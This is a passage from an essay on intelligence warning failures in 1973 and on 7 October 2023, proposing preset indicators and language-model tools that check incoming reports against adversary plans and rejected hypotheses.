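A reply would be more useful if its author had to name the evidence that would change their mind, say who would look for it, and set a date to revisit the decision. Gilboa similarly recommends that analysts choose between at least two possibilities and then keep examining the rejected ones as well as the chosen one. A language model can easily do this by checking every new report against the rejected hypothesis and sending the result to both the dissenter and the officer who overruled her.

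The duty to reply has to be selective, or a model could produce more objections than its readers can handle. An agency could require a reply only when the model's probability crosses the level at which some available measure becomes worthwhile.

### Indicators that trigger action

With preset indicators, officials agree before a crisis which events will trigger which measures, so nobody has to be persuaded during it. The best indicators come from the adversary's own plan. According to Marwan's telegram, Egypt's war plan called for moving some naval vessels to Libya 36 hours before the attack and the national airline's aircraft 24 hours before. On 5 October, Egyptian airliners due in Cairo from London and Munich flew to Benghazi without their passengers. People at the departure gate could have seen this, but they would have needed to know the plan to recognize it as preparation for an attack.

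A model is more useful for checking reports against a captured plan than for arguing with ministers, because it can compare a long plan with thousands of reports every day. In 2023, Jericho Wall, the Hamas attack plan, could have supplied a list of signs to look for, including practice attacks on communities, drone flights along the fence and knowledge of the cameras' positions, all of which the sentries had reported.

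An indicator can fail if an adversary triggers it so often that analysts stop treating it as a warning. Hamas did this, intentionally or not, by activating SIM cards in exercises. An indicator can also fail if it tracks only new movements. After the Egyptian exercise of spring 1973, much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the Suez Canal, so less had to be moved in the autumn. A list of indicators should therefore count equipment already in place as well as new arrivals.

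Decision-makers may also treat a lack of warnings as evidence that they are safe. Before 1973, Israel had hidden listening devices in Egypt, which its leaders regarded as insurance against surprise. Zeira testified that he relied on these devices to show him if his analysts were wrong. He kept them switched off until a few days before the war and then ran them for only a few hours. They picked up nothing unusual, and leaders took this as another reason to accept the estimate. An AI monitor could mislead in the same way if an agency had stopped collecting the messages the monitor was supposed to read. The monitor should report each day what it has and has not received, so that decision-makers can distinguish missing data from a lack of activity.

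A trigger that depends on someone reading a warning also does nothing if no one reads it. JNS's *IDF unit sent dramatic warning before Oct. 7* cites Hebrew media reports that no one read a warning Unit 8200 issued the day before the attack. Under the army's protocol, that warning should have put the whole Gaza sector on high alert. For minor measures such as waking a garrison, the system could issue the alert itself, and a named officer would have to give reasons to cancel it. A general mobilisation is too expensive and provocative to trigger automatically, so ministers should still make that decision.

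Israel's current reforms do more to get intelligence to commanders than to encourage dissent. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*, describes forward intelligence centres among the fighting units, twice as many intelligence officers in each battalion, and collection specialists in every combat brigade. A battalion commander like Ohayon might now get his hour's notice from an officer in his own headquarters. The army also wants to process and refine reports before they arrive, to spare commanders from information overload. That is sensible under fire, but the estimate of 5 October 1973 had also been refined, in a process that removed the views of five out of six analysts.
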